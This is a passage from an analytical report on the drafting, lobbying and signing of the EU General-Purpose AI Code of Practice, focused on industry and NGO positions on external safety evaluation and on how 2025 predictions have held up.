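| Remove harmful manipulation from the main list of risks | Microsoft | Kept |
| Remove large-scale discrimination from that list | Joint paper | No longer on the list |

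The December draft set a target for larger companies to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work. The experts removed it in March, along with all the other numerical indicators. These included a positive assessment of the Framework by an external auditor, an early hint of the compliance audits that the Code now leaves to companies' judgement. The December draft also called for "frequent security reviews by an accredited third party", but the final text requires outside reviewers only if internal expertise is inadequate.

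None of this proves that the companies caused the changes. On discrimination, for example, the experts had themselves asked for views on removing it. But Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which investigate lobbying, concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on".

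The official record supports that to some extent. The third draft lists workshops for providers among the main features of the process up to March. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions additional workshops for civil society only as a plan for the last round. Even with this access, the companies did not get their most important request about external evaluation.

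### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the full Code in the summer of 2025. In doing so, Google and Microsoft accepted a clause that they had said a few months earlier went beyond the law.

Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July that the Code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. He was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. The last two concerns might apply to external evaluation, but he did not mention it.

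xAI announced the next day that it would sign only the Safety and Security Chapter. It supported the part of the Code that promotes safety, but considered other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. The company therefore accepted the duty to use external evaluators while rejecting rules that most of its competitors signed.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that the Code would throttle the development of the most advanced models in Europe. His objection resembles the legal argument in the lobbying papers, but he did not single out external evaluation either. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any model that the Act covers, and explain how it does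 so without the Code.

Outsiders can infer little about what a company does after signing the Code from the signature alone. OpenAI has linked its published framework to the Code by name, while Anthropic has referred only to "other regulatory requirements". Only the AI Office can compare either company's description with the unredacted documents.

### How the drafters and supporters defend the Code

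The chairs and vice-chairs wrote in the notes to their second draft that some respondents wanted stricter rules on external assessment than the first draft contained, while others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Providers feared that outside testing would become "a de facto pre-approval regime".

The drafters replied that a company would send the results to the AI Office only at release, and would not have to follow the assessors' recommendations. They also left room for governments to recognise each other's assessments, and did not require assessors to be based in the EU. This addresses the fear of pre-approval well, but it also means that an external assessor who finds a model dangerous cannot stop its release.

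By March, the drafters were defending the whole Code as proportionate, arguing that commitments should be stricter where the risk is higher or less certain, and simpler for small companies. They also wanted providers to compete on safety, so they thought a company that found a less burdensome method with equal or better results should get credit. They conceded that the third draft still lacked the "clarity and coherence" they expected of the final text.

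Among supporters, interface made the most direct case for outside assessment. It argued that stringent third-party checks would protect citizens' rights and the integrity of companies' safety processes, and would give European businesses the assurance they need to build on these models. Industry might share the last argument, because a hospital or bank that buys access to a model has no practical way to test it for dangerous abilities itself. But the Code does not guarantee that buyers will see the results of outside assessments.

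Campos, who sees the Code as a possible global standard, defends its focus. He gives the example of a company training three models at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can demonstrate that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has very little extra to do for them. On this view, the supposed loophole that critics object to keeps effort on the model that matters most. The example is less reassuring about a successor that is almost equal.

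*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) places the Code at "a pivotal moment" for digital governance and describes it as a tool for complying with the Act while other bodies develop the technical standards. This interim role is modest, but it gives the Code's definitions considerable influence over what the standards will contain.

### Critics who find the Code too weak

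In March 2025, WITNESS said that the third draft had "heavily eroded" the transparency provisions and weakened third-party evaluation. It wanted the final version to reinforce the Act rather than create loopholes in it. The July text partly addressed this criticism by dropping the exemption for internal expertise, but it kept the exemption for similarly safe models.

Politicians who had negotiated the Act were more concerned about which risks companies must assess. Seven members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

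The change the critics identified is real, and it also limits external evaluation. If a company decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk for its model, neither the company nor an outside evaluator has to test for it. In response, the companies argued in the joint paper that discrimination depends heavily on how a customer uses a model and is hard to measure in the model alone. The critics and the companies can both be right, since a risk that is hard to measure can still be large.

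### Critics who find it too burdensome

Industry's complaints about the March draft mostly concerned paperwork. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve European digital associations called the draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction" and said its reporting obligations were still too cumbersome. The joint paper had argued that reviews of whether a company follows its own Framework would divert people from reducing risk, and that the Model Report was enough for the AI Office to assess compliance.

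This argument has some merit, because the same few experts often run the tests and write the reports. But it is somewhat inconsistent with the companies' opposition to external evaluation, in which an outside team does some of the work that the company's own specialists would otherwise do.

Criticism softened with the final text. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, welcomed it on the day of publication as simpler than the early drafts and closer to the wording of the law. Bitkom still wanted much less bureaucracy and changes to testing and review duties that it called very extensive but vaguely worded. The complaint about vagueness is fair for terms such as "negligible" and "appropriate". More precise terms would make the duties easier to plan for but would leave less room for generous interpretation.

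BSA (2025), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, praised the Code's flexibility, its protection of trade secrets and its "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", though it again asked for changes to the timetable. The version it praised still made external evaluation the default. Either the industry's legal objection was less fundamental than Microsoft's April paper suggested, or BSA's members cared more about the other improvements.

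### Predictions from 2025 and what has happened since

A company does not need the Office's permission to release a model, so the fear of a pre-approval regime has not come true so far. The Commission can now order interim measures against a release, but that power is part of enforcing the Act and applies whether or not a company has signed the Code.

The companies judged the number of models more accurately than the drafters did. The joint paper warned in February 2025 that more and more models would pass the computing threshold. In March, the drafters still assumed that only a few would, and thought that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this. By July, an estimate co-written by an AI Office official was about 33 models.

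The predicted shortage of evaluators is harder to judge. No company is publicly known to have looked for an evaluator and failed to find one. But METR was among the evaluators that both Anthropic and OpenAI brought into their offices in autumn 2026, which suggests that the pool is still small. Less prominent developers may find it harder to secure the same teams.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave those evaluators deeper access than the companies' red line implied was acceptable. This isn't necessarily a change of mind, since neither company is known to have endorsed the joint paper. It is too early to tell whether the arrangements are secure, but two leading developers evidently consider the risk manageable, which makes it harder for a third to argue that no safe arrangement exists.

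Kaplan's prediction that the Code would throttle European AI would be difficult to test even with years of data. A company can delay a European launch because of the Code, the rest of the AI Act, privacy law or a shortage of computing power, and it can choose which reason to give publicly.

WITNESS's warning about exemptions would be easy to check if companies published how many models skipped outside evaluation and on what grounds, but they do not have to.
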